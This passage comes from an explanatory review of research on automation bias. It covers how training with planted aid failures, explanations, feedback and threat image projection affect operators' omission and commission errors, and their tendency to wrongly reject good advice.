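Skitka reports that students given the explanation did significantly better than both other groups, and that the order to verify had no effect by itself. The published averages suggest some caution about both findings. About 32 crews received each kind of instruction, and their results varied widely. The explanation's advantage over the ordinary instructions is fairly clear, but its advantage over a plain order to verify could be due to chance. The order to verify may also have had a small benefit that the experiment could not detect.

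None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to report, and about half of the crews missed at least one. An unreported event, unlike a wrong directive, gives people no occasion to remember what they have learned about checking.

Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive, but it made no difference. The prompt appeared with right and wrong directives alike, so it didn't show which ones needed attention, and people may soon have stopped noticing it. A prompt that appeared only when the aid was uncertain would carry more information, but Skitka did not test one.

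A second crew member did not help either, even though two people have more chances to spot a mistake. Skitka cites research in which people put in less effort when they shared a task. In one experiment on detecting brief flashes on a screen, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Skitka also gave the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems, to represent a real co-pilot's navigation and communication duties, and told them to help monitor the flight. The result may therefore apply only to crews whose second member is busy with other work. A parallel study at NASA found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of pilots, but it did not test pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

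These students met six wrong directives during their flights and on average still followed more than half of them. But people can learn from a failure only if they discover it, and a student who pressed a button for a gauge that had never left its normal range may not have realised that anything was wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that experiencing failures does no good. Operators in the cabin simulation soon discover a wrong repair because the alarm stays red. A trainer who uses false advice needs to make sure that trainees who accept it find out it was wrong.

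### More practice with the aid

Longer training is another obvious remedy. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots ten minutes of manual practice, then 30 or 60 minutes of practice with an automated flight simulation. The automation's reliability was low, moderate or high. The task was similar to that in the earlier flight simulation experiments.

Singh and colleagues found that people became more complacent when reliability was high and constant. They do not list any benefit from the extra half hour of practice among their main findings. This would be expected if people learn from what the automation does. An extra half hour includes fewer failures when the automation is more reliable, so the amount of practice is a poor measure of what someone has had the chance to learn.

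People were less complacent with less reliable automation, which fits the idea that failures keep people alert. But this is weak evidence that training helps, because people with less reliable automation would also have had more reason to watch it during the test. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary reliability in training and then give everyone the same automation in the test.

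### Reducing errors and preventing them

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If this means that no training has any effect, it conflicts with the cabin experiments and with Skitka's finding that explaining the errors helped.

Dietrich Manzey, who wrote the review with Raja Parasuraman, does not seem to have meant it that way. Two years later, Manzey and colleagues suggested that direct experience of failures may be effective against automation bias. They cited the review in recommending that training designers consider it.

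The statement fits some kinds of training better than others. Skitka found no effect from ordering people to verify the advice or reminding them on the screen, and the review holds that simple practice does not overcome complacency. None of these gives operators new information about how the aid fails, whereas a false diagnosis does if the operator discovers it. Explaining the errors also seems to have helped, so the difference is not simply between experience and instruction.

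Training may reduce errors without preventing them. After the explanation, Skitka's students still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Two of the 44 students who had met an early failure in the cabin still followed the advice when it next failed. Nobody did so in one group, but that doesn't prove prevention, because if each student had a 13% chance of following the wrong diagnosis, a group of 22 would still make no errors about one time in 20. On this reading, the review is right that training does not prevent automation bias, and the experiments are evidence that some training reduces it.

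The value of reducing errors depends on the consequences of each mistake. If the overall rates in the cabin experiment applied elsewhere, operators would follow five of every 100 wrong diagnoses instead of 20. That would save a lot of time in work where each mistake wastes a few hours. But five would still be too many if one mistake could kill someone, and the organisation would need another safeguard that did not depend on the operator's attention.

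It is also uncertain whether meeting a failure teaches operators more than a good explanation does. In the cabin experiments, the comparison groups received a warning and, in the larger experiment, an instruction to cross-check. The experimenters did not explain to them what kinds of error people make with decision aids or how to avoid them, as Skitka's did for some students. Some of the apparent advantage of meeting a failure may therefore exist only because the comparison groups were told so little. To measure what the failure adds, an experiment could give everyone the full explanation and then expose only half of them to a false diagnosis.

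## Does practice with one kind of failure help with another?

An aid can miss a fault, misdiagnose one, stop working or pass on falsified data, and few courses have time to cover every version of each. Trainers can safely leave some out only if practice with one kind of failure helps people with the others. In the most direct test, the cabin experiment, Bahner and colleagues trained some people with missed alarms, then tested everyone with both missed alarms and a false diagnosis.

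### Missed alarms, then a false diagnosis

Half of the participants had experienced two missed alarms in training, and the rest had received only a warning. In the test, everyone worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th. The experimenters excluded one of the 24 participants for not following instructions.

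| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training clearly helped with the first missed alarm. The percentages correspond to two people out of 11 and eight out of ten, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 80 percentage points. The trained group also checked the cabin readings more often when the aid was silent, opening about 19 a minute in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, compared with 14 in the other group. This difference was only just statistically significant.

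By the second missed alarm, the untrained group had caught up. One missed alarm on the job had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. The 13th fault may also have been easier to spot than the tenth, but the trained group did no better on it than on the tenth, which is some evidence against a large difference in difficulty. If one missed alarm was enough to teach the untrained group, the training spared people only their first omission error. That benefit is small in a simulation but large in a plant where the first missed alarm could cause an accident. Learning on the job also requires people to discover the problem they missed, and outside a simulation they may never do so.

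The training had no detectable effect on commission errors. Seventeen of the 23 participants ordered the wrong repair at the 14th fault, in almost equal numbers from each group. This comparison is flawed because the untrained group had by then met two missed alarms, compared with the trained group's four. The groups also did not differ in how thoroughly they checked the first nine diagnoses, which is a fairer comparison because the aid had not yet failed in the test.

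The flaw also makes the result more striking, because everyone had just worked through two missed alarms and most people still accepted the wrong diagnosis that followed. However, there was no comparison group that hadn't met a missed alarm, so the experiment cannot show whether missed alarms gave slight protection. With about a dozen people in each group, an even split is also compatible with a true difference of 30 points in either direction.

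The people who caught the false diagnosis had also checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly. On the first nine faults, they opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed the false diagnosis. But they had not monitored the cabin more closely while the aid was silent, and they had not noticed more of the faults it failed to report. A trainer therefore cannot assume that someone who monitors carefully when the aid is silent will also question its diagnoses.

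### Trust in the parts of an aid

The laboratory's earlier study, which used false diagnoses in training, found the reverse. People checked diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely while the aid was silent. In each experiment, practice with a failure improved how people dealt with the function that had failed but not the other function. Bahner and colleagues infer that operators judge an aid's alarms and diagnoses separately, and they recommend that training include failures of every function.

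The experiment with a week between training and test fits this conclusion, since people who had trained with missed faults still showed very strong automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault. Related evidence comes from a driving simulator, where drivers whose automated car handled a critical situation badly at the start trusted it less for the rest of the drive. But a display that sometimes showed nonexistent dangers did not affect drivers' trust while the car was driving properly. They seem to have distinguished between what the car displayed and how it drove.

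Other findings suggest that distrust can spread. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported in 1996 that distrust of one function of a system extended to others. In the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance. Training with false alarms might therefore carry over to missed alarms better than training with false diagnoses. A false diagnosis from the aid in the cabin still comes with a correct alarm, so the operator has no obvious reason to doubt the alarms.

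Whether operators should judge an aid's alarms and diagnoses separately depends on why the aid failed. If it missed a small leak because its designers set the alarm threshold too high, its diagnoses of larger leaks may be as good as ever, and doubting them would waste time. If it missed the leak because a sensor was stuck, any diagnosis that uses the same sensor is suspect too. Operators who learn only which function failed cannot tell these cases apart, so trainers should also explain the cause.

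Bahner and colleagues also concluded that omission and commission errors are independent phenomena. Twenty-three people are too few to establish that, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote two years later, treats the underlying problems as overlapping. The two views can be reconciled. Both kinds of error may come from paying too little attention, but people are reminded to check only when an alarm sounds.

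### Wrong advice and absent advice

Some failures do more harm than others. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had participants diagnose problems in a simulated environmental process. After several trials of perfect advice, an automated aid gave one group a wrong answer and another group no answer. A control group never had an aid.

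While the advice was correct, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. When it was wrong or disappeared, people were slower and less accurate, and their workload increased. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. Neither group expected a failure, which matters because people in earlier comparisons of the two failures had differed in how much they expected an error.

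Similarly, airport screeners missed more knives when an automated detection system marked the wrong part of an X-ray image than when it marked nothing.

Practice with the aid switched off only partly prepares operators to catch wrong advice. An operator can see when advice is missing, and then does the diagnosis from the beginning. To catch advice that is wrong but plausible, the operator has to doubt it, find a reading that could contradict it, understand what the reading shows, and then act against the aid. Practice without the aid helps operators learn what a reading such as the flow rate should be, which they need to know to recognise a contradiction, but it doesn't give them practice in doubting the advice.

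The engineering students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment had this kind of preparation, including a full block without the aid, yet 18 of 42 followed the aid's one wrong diagnosis.

Professional experience offers more protection against wrong advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

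These drops overstate the harm of wrong suggestions, because they compare them with right suggestions, which probably helped, rather than with no suggestion. The experienced readers may also have differed from the others in more than practice. Still, people with long experience of reading mammograms misread more than half of those that came with a wrong suggestion, so their years of practice had not made them reliable at catching bad advice.

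None of this directly tests whether practice with the aid switched off helps people catch wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues measured how much damage each kind of failure did, not whether practice with one prepares people for the other. A proper test would train one group with the aid switched off and another with false diagnoses, for the same length of time, then give both groups a new false diagnosis. Until someone does this, the case against relying on practice without the aid rests on the different skills involved and on how often skilled people still follow wrong advice. Practice without the aid may be valuable for other reasons, particularly for maintaining manual skills.

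### Predictable and unpredictable drills

Even practice with the right kind of failure may not help much if trainees know what is coming. In an interview with PsyPost (2018), the researcher Annemarie Landman discussed a study in which airline pilots faced a surprise stall. People who are surprised have to work out what is happening before they can respond, and scripted drills give them no practice at this. Landman called the resulting skills "brittle". Casner, Geven and Williams reached a similar conclusion in their 2013 work on airline training for abnormal events. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, warns in its research on startle and surprise that pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

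Landman added that it was still unclear how best to train for surprise. A later simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots partly answers this. All practised 14 short flights in an unfamiliar light twin-engine aircraft, with either an engine or a rudder failure in each. For ten pilots, the instructors announced the failure and the correct response beforehand, and repeated each kind of failure before moving to the next. When the other ten met a new problem, they knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the timing of the failure, the side affected and the wind also varied, and different failures alternated. After their first attempt at each problem, they learned what had happened, then tried a variation.

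The pilots with unpredictable practice took longer to identify some of the failures during training. Shortly afterwards, they did much better in a surprise test at a different airport, in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder then became much less effective. Nine of the ten landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten who had practised predictable failures. Even in groups this small, chance would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

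The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately, but had never practised landing with both. The group that performed better seems to have learned principles that applied to the combination, such as how the controls lose their effect at low speed. The experiment does not show whether surprise or variety mattered more, because the same pilots trained with both. It also does not show how long the benefit lasts.

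Another test is more relevant to wrong advice. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to show a speed that fell steadily below the true one. The pilots could detect the error by comparing the indicated speed with the aircraft's pitch, vertical speed and speed over the ground. Those with unpredictable practice identified the problem after an average of 118 seconds and the others after 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had included this test as a control and expected no difference. Still, the result suggests a limit to varied practice, which helped greatly with a new combination of familiar failures, but there is no clear evidence that it helped with an instrument that gave false information.

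Trainers using failure exposure should therefore vary which diagnoses are wrong, when the errors occur and which readings expose them, and should not announce the errors in advance. A course that always plants the error in the third exercise, or always misdiagnoses a leak as a blockage, may teach people to recognise the exercise rather than to detect wrong advice. This recommendation is an inference, because the pilots dealt with aircraft faults and had no decision aid.

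Studies of automated cars have the same problem with repetition. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers supervised a car that steered itself round a bend. Partway through each 15-second trial, the steering began to drift without warning, and the driver had to notice and take over. The experimenters repeated four degrees of drift six times each. They mixed in 24 trials that each differed from the rest, because repeated failures become predictable and people get practised at handling those particular ones.

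How quickly drivers responded depended on how severe the drift was and whether they were also doing a memory task. A model based on the results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. These drivers knew their job was to keep the car on the road and met a failure in every trial, so drivers on a long, uneventful journey might well do worse. But Mole and colleagues studied how people respond to silent failures and did not compare ways of training them.

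Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposed an experiment to test this with drivers. One group would train only in routine situations, and another would also train in extreme ones. The training would include examples of the car's assistance system missing hazards and reacting to hazards that were not there. About a month later, both groups would face some situations from the training and some new ones. The proposal contains no results, but its design would separate what drivers remember about particular failures from what they can apply to others.

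### Advice falsified to look normal

Spoofed advice is harder to catch than an ordinary wrong diagnosis, because the readings that would expose it may be false too. None of the experiments above trained people with spoofed advice and then tested whether they could catch it, so they provide only indirect evidence about such training.

The closest study of a cyberattack measured trust. Payre (2022), in *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, had 38 people ride in a simulated automated car and experience both an obvious ransomware attack on its display and a silent failure of the turn signals. Trust fell after the failures, especially after the ransomware attack. An attacker who wants people to follow false advice would avoid anything so visible. A drill built around an obvious attack might lower trainees' trust without giving them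 practice in finding a subtle one.

An experiment with a simulated robotic arm comes closer to the operator's problem. Wickens described it in a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021). Participants practised for several hours with automation that worked perfectly. On the seventh trial, the system received the wrong coordinates and guided the arm towards a table, and the warning that should have sounded near a hazard failed at the same time. People who had let an autopilot follow the guidance line did worst. Those who steered by hand along the same line did about as well as people without automation. Participants faced wrong guidance and a silent warning together, as they might in a spoofing attack, although the experiment did not simulate an attacker.

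Wickens also reported a study of 48 people with air traffic control experience. After a period of perfect advice, a collision-avoidance aid recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into other traffic. Half of the participants could see the raw data behind the advice on an extra display of the aircraft's vertical positions, and they handled this first failure much better than the rest. But if an adversary had falsified the altitude data, the display would have shown the false altitudes, and the bad advice would have looked right.

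Suppose an operator in the cabin can check a diagnosis against four readings, but an attacker has falsified two of them to agree with it. If the operator opens two at random, the chance of seeing at least one true reading is five in six, because only one of the six possible pairs is entirely false. If the attacker has falsified three of the four, the chance falls to one in two. It falls further if the attacker knows which readings operators usually open and falsifies those.

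An operator who sees a true reading still has to decide which reading to believe. If an attacker has falsified three of the four readings, an operator who opens all of them and goes with the majority will be misled. The number of readings that agree matters less than whether they come from separate sources. If the oxygen level and the graph of its history both depend on one sensor, they count as one piece of evidence.

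Practice with ordinary false diagnoses may still help operators during an attack. They still need to check each diagnosis, so the habit of checking should carry over, but their choice of what to check it against may not. In the cabin experiments, every reading was true, so participants could learn that any reading that contradicted the diagnosis meant the aid was wrong. During an attack, that rule could lead them to reject a correct diagnosis because of one falsified reading.

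Training for spoofed advice would therefore have to teach which instruments share an input and which are independent, and give trainees practice in switching to an independent one. Operators may not do this unprompted. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, point out that a backup instrument protects against failure only if operators switch their attention to it, and people trained in their simulation adapted poorly. Trainers should also vary which source they falsify. If they always falsify the oxygen sensor, trainees may learn to distrust that sensor instead of looking for readings that do not depend on it.

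## Does the training make people reject good advice?

Failure exposure may make operators suspicious of all advice instead of teaching them to recognise wrong advice. The training would then produce algorithm aversion.

Training operators to check more does not necessarily make them reject good advice. In the cabin simulation, operators can tell clearly from the readings whether a diagnosis is right, so those who check properly will reject only the wrong ones. The risk is greater when the evidence is ambiguous or the operator has no time to look at it, because the only way to catch more errors is then to reject more advice.

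The cabin experiments mostly measured how often people followed wrong diagnoses, so they give little evidence about how often trained people reject correct ones. In the experiment with 88 students, those who had experienced an early failure took about as long as the others to decide when the diagnosis was correct, which weakly suggests that they had not become suspicious of everything. Other evidence comes from experiments on trust and on aids that make different kinds of error.

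### How trust falls and recovers

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude that affects how people rely on automation. A fall in trust is therefore a reason to expect people to reject more advice, but not proof that they have.

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err.

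*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* discusses one possible reason, which is that people expect automation to be flawless. When the aid makes an error, they judge it harshly and underestimate how reliable it is. Exposing people to failures in training might soften this reaction by correcting the expectation early. That would fit the cabin experiment, where trust fell less after the second failure.

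How long distrust lasts depends partly on what the automation does next. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in its automatic controllers. A fault affected their trust over several trials. They monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it, so a fall in trust can improve checking as well as discourage use.

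Lee and Neville Moray fitted an equation to ratings of this kind. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it in a report for the US Air Force. With the coefficients multiplied out, it is

Tₜ = 0.57Tₜ₋₁ − 0.74Fₜ + 0.30Fₜ₋₁ + 0.062Pₜ − 0.013Pₜ₋₁

where T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, F is the size of the fault, and P is the system's performance as a percentage of its best. The subscript t marks the current trial and t−1 the one before. The largest fault, in which the automation was off by about 35%, has a value of 4.

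If this fault occurs once and performance stays the same, trust falls by about three points (0.74 × 4). On the next trial, with the fault gone, trust is only about half a point below its old level, and the gap then shrinks by 43% on each trial. If the fault continues instead, trust eventually falls by about four points, and on the first trial after the repair it is still more than one point below its old level.

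The equation therefore describes a sharp fall in trust followed by a fairly quick recovery, at least while people keep seeing the automation work. But someone who stops consulting an aid no longer sees its correct advice, and may have little reason to trust it again.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found a similar recovery in a driving simulator. Their 40 drivers could watch videos while the car drove itself. During one 15-minute drive, the car twice swerved strongly for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third, whether the failure came early or late. Among the 20 drivers who experienced it early, trust recovered fully. They watched the road more when the car failed, but soon went back to watching it as little as before. The recovery in trust is reassuring about algorithm aversion, but the result is less encouraging for training because the extra checking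 disappeared too.

Trust recovers less easily when an aid is very unreliable at first. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people 300 trials of a colour-identification task with an automated aid. Trust fell when the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliable, but rose when it improved from 70% to 100%. A course that begins with an aid that is wrong half the time could therefore leave trainees distrusting it even after its advice becomes correct.

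### False alarms and missed alarms

People who often hear false alarms may start to ignore true ones too. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It depends partly on the alarm's positive predictive value, which is the chance that the danger is real when the alarm sounds.

The share of alarms that are true can be much lower at work than in an experiment. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated aid that marked possible mines on sonar images. At one setting, it marked 45 of 50 mines and gave 12 false alarms on 50 images without mines, so 79% of its alarms were true. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, instead of half, the same aid would give about 26 false alarms for every true one.

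Planting false alarms during training lowers the aid's predictive value, so it is sensible for trainees to ignore some alarms during the course. But they may keep ignoring alarms at work, even if the aid there gives few false ones.

Missed alarms change behaviour differently from false alarms. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses. The experimenters made both errors equally noticeable, because false alarms might otherwise do more damage by being more conspicuous. People followed warnings less often when the aid was prone to false alarms, and depended less on its silence when it was prone to misses. Trust fell by similar amounts in both cases, so a questionnaire about trust would not have distinguished the two reactions.

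These effects may be weaker with an aid that rarely errs. Yamani (2025) notes in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that earlier experiments used unrealistically high error rates of about 30%. When errors are rare, people may not notice which kind an aid tends to make.

The cabin experiments suggest that trainees probably have to practise with false diagnoses to learn to catch them, and this practice is also the most likely to make them doubt correct ones. Planting only missed alarms should make trainees watch more closely without making them reject advice, but it probably wouldn't teach them to catch false diagnoses.

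### How more caught errors can leave accuracy unchanged

An invented example shows how much harm rejecting good advice can do. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations, 950 right and 50 wrong. Before training, operators reject 2% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. After training, they reject 10% and 80%. When they reject a recommendation, they decide for themselves and are right 80% of the time.

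| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations rejected | 19 | 95 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 20 | 40 |
| Errors from following wrong advice | 30 | 10 |
| Errors after rejecting advice | 7.8 | 27 |
| Total errors | 37.8 | 37.0 |

The operators now catch twice as many wrong recommendations, but their total errors have hardly changed. They reject 96 more recommendations than before, only 20 of which are wrong. Rejecting those 20 prevents 20 errors, but the operators make about 19 new ones when they decide all 96 cases themselves.

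Signal detection theory can separate better judgement from greater suspicion. If H is the share of wrong advice that operators reject and F is the share of right advice that they reject, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 50% becomes zero, smaller shares become negative and larger ones positive. A high criterion means that operators are reluctant to reject advice.

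Before training, z(H) is −0.25 and z(F) is −2.05, which gives a sensitivity of 1.80 and a criterion of 1.15. After training, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −1.28, so sensitivity rises to 2.12 and the criterion falls to 0.22. The operators have become somewhat better at telling wrong advice from right, and much more willing to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong.

If only the criterion had changed, the operators would have rejected about 75% of the wrong advice and 13% of the right advice. Greater readiness to reject alone would have raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 75%, most of the way to 80%, but total errors would have risen to about 45.

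If the training had improved only the operators' sensitivity, they would have caught just 46% of the wrong recommendations, but they would have rejected only about 1% of the right ones. Total errors would have fallen to 34, compared with the 37 they actually made. The training improved their judgement, but it also made them more suspicious, which cancelled most of the benefit.

Some extra suspicion would have helped. Operators who are right 80% of the time on their own should reject a recommendation when it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Before training they were slightly too reluctant to reject recommendations, and afterwards they were much too willing. With their improved sensitivity and the best possible criterion, about 0.73, they would have made about 32 errors.

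The result also depends on how well operators do without the aid, so teaching them to doubt it is risky if they lack the skill to make the decisions themselves. If they were right 90% of the time after rejecting advice, the same training would reduce total errors from about 34 to 24, but if they were right only 70% of the time, errors would rise from about 42 to 51.

Suspicion also does more harm as the aid improves. If only ten of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and operators rejected the same shares of right and wrong recommendations as before, the training would increase total errors from about 11 to 23.

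These totals count all errors equally, so the extra suspicion could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did far more harm than an operator's own mistakes.

### What a trial has to count

A trial that counted only how often people followed wrong advice would show this training cutting those errors from 30 to ten, but would leave out the 19 new errors elsewhere. To judge the training, researchers have to record how often people accept right advice, how often they accept wrong advice, and how many of their final decisions are correct.

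A trial of the training also has to measure how long decisions take and how well people perform other tasks. If each decision without the aid's advice takes five minutes, 96 more of them take eight hours. Operators with no spare time must take those hours from other work, such as watching other instruments, and a trial with only one task won't detect the harm to that work.

How much the training appears to help also depends on the share of wrong advice in the test. Suppose the experimenters test the same operators with 500 right and 500 wrong recommendations, to get more data on wrong advice. The training would then appear to cut total errors from 342 to 190. An experiment can include extra wrong advice to measure H and F more precisely, but it should then calculate total errors using the share of wrong advice people will meet at work. Even that result may be too favourable, because people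 who meet a lot of wrong advice in the test may become readier to reject advice than they would be on the job.

Research on AI advice increasingly uses measures of this kind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. "Reliance" here means accepting advice, whereas Meyer uses the word for trusting an alarm's silence. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

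Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people changed their minds. Agreement can mislead because a person who accepts the AI's diagnosis may have reached the same one independently. To account for this, most of the studies they reviewed asked people to decide before they saw the advice and again afterwards. But committing to an answer first may make people think more independently than they would at work.

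In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used this method with doctors, who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each doctor worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. After each case, the doctor learned the correct diagnosis and rated the AI from 0 to 10. The experimenters measured reliance in cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

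When their trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Lowering trust may therefore lead people to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. But nobody assigned the doctors to high or low trust, so something else, such as how confident they felt about the cases, could explain part of the difference.

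The rejected correct diagnoses matter even though the doctors' own first diagnoses, made without the AI, were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than the AI's. In these cases the doctor had disagreed with a correct AI, so the first diagnosis must have been wrong. A doctor who kept it made an error that the AI could have prevented. A person's chance of being right after rejecting advice can therefore be much lower than their overall accuracy, and a trial has to measure that chance directly.

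### Teaching people to tell good advice from bad

In the invented example, better training would raise sensitivity without making operators too ready to reject advice. There is no reliable method for achieving this. Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it reduced appropriate reliance and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may not apply to experienced operators.

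Feedback after every case is an obvious remedy, because it shows trainees when they wrongly rejected advice as well as when they wrongly accepted it. People may not learn on their own that they rejected good advice. In the example, the trained operators reject 95 correct recommendations but still make the right decision in 76 of those cases. Without feedback on the aid's advice, they would see no reason to have accepted it in those 76 cases.

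But feedback alone doesn't guarantee good judgement. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study learned the correct answer after every case, yet their reliance still varied with their trust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on their performance while the aid's reliability rose or fell. Their trust declined in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. Knowing that a diagnosis was wrong may not help someone recognise the next wrong one. Trainers can make feedback more useful by showing which readings contradicted a wrong diagnosis, and which supported a correct one that trainees rejected.

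Another remedy is to tell people what kinds of error the aid tends to make. Knocton and colleagues tested this with 70 people, mostly students, who used the sonar aid at two settings to search for mines. One setting gave false alarms on 12% of the images without mines. The other gave false alarms on 24% but missed fewer mines. The aid was right on 83% of images at both settings. Before each block, the researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and what it meant.

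Those who received this information trusted the aid more and were about equally ready to report a mine at both settings. The others became readier to report mines when the aid gave more false alarms. But the information did not improve anyone's sensitivity, which is the ability to tell mines from other objects. At the setting that gave more false alarms, people were worse at this with the aid than they had become without it.

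The experimenters measured sensitivity to mines, not to wrong advice, and gave no feedback during the test. Even so, the result suggests that stating an aid's error rates can steady people's criterion without improving their judgement. That would be useful at the end of a course with many planted errors. A trainer could tell trainees how often the real aid is wrong, then let them practise at that rate, so that they don't go back to work expecting an error in every third diagnosis.

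Explaining where and why the aid fails can help trainees decide whether to accept its advice in a particular case. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who knew why their aid might err trusted it more. But an explanation that made people accept all advice more readily would also increase commission errors, so the explanation has to help trainees recognise when the aid is likely to be wrong.

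Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the example occur in 100 cases that operators can recognise, such as those in which a certain sensor has just restarted. The other ten occur in the remaining 900 cases. If operators decide the 100 risky cases themselves and accept the advice in the rest, they make 20 errors in the first group and ten in the second. They catch as many wrong recommendations as the suspicious operators, 40, but make 30 errors instead of 37 and reject 60 correct recommendations instead of 95.

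The aid itself could also help people judge individual cases. Srinivasan and Thomason had their simulated AI give reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Short forced pauses reduced over-reliance but did not make people more likely to accept good advice. People had to report their trust after every case, because the researchers could not infer it accurately enough from behaviour.

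Teaching operators an aid's weak points works only while those weak points stay the same. A software update can remove one weakness and introduce another. Trained operators may then reject advice that has become reliable and accept advice that has become unreliable. Trainers need to retest the aid after each update and tell operators what has changed.

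## How long does the effect last, and do planted errors renew it?

Operators may work with an aid for years after a training course, but most experiments on failure exposure test people within hours or days. The longest delay appears to be one week, in the process-control experiment described earlier, which found no clear advantage for people who had trained with wrong diagnoses. Nobody has shown whether a benefit would last a month, or how often operators would need a refresher.

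Another process-control experiment suggests that people adjust to whatever automation they are currently using. Forty people trained for three hours with a system that was right either every time or half the time. In a later two-and-a-half-hour test, the system was right either every time or 60% of the time. People became complacent when the system was reliable in the test, and their training made little difference. If the groups were equal in size, each combination had only ten people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

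If operators adjust this readily, an organisation may have to keep showing them errors at work. Airports already do something similar when they plant weapons for screeners to find, as do employers when they send staff fake phishing emails.

### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe how it works in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The software picks a pre-recorded X-ray of a weapon, positions it in the image of a passenger's bag, and matches its colour and brightness to the objects it overlaps. When the screener reports the weapon, the software immediately reveals that it was fictional.

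The system also scores screeners. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted weapons. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

Some evidence suggests that TIP improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted it, compared with airports that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But they note that performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how large the benefit is or whether false alarms rose too. The score on planted weapons doesn't measure false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score.

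Planting wrong advice would share TIP's main advantage, because the organisation knows the right answer and can tell the operator at once. But a screener looks for an object, while an operator who receives a wrong diagnosis has to find evidence against a recommendation that looks normal. TIP is closer to a missed alarm. If an airport's automated detector marks suspicious objects, the trainer could project a weapon and leave it unmarked, to see whether the screener still searches areas the detector hasn't marked.

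### People find what the trainer plants

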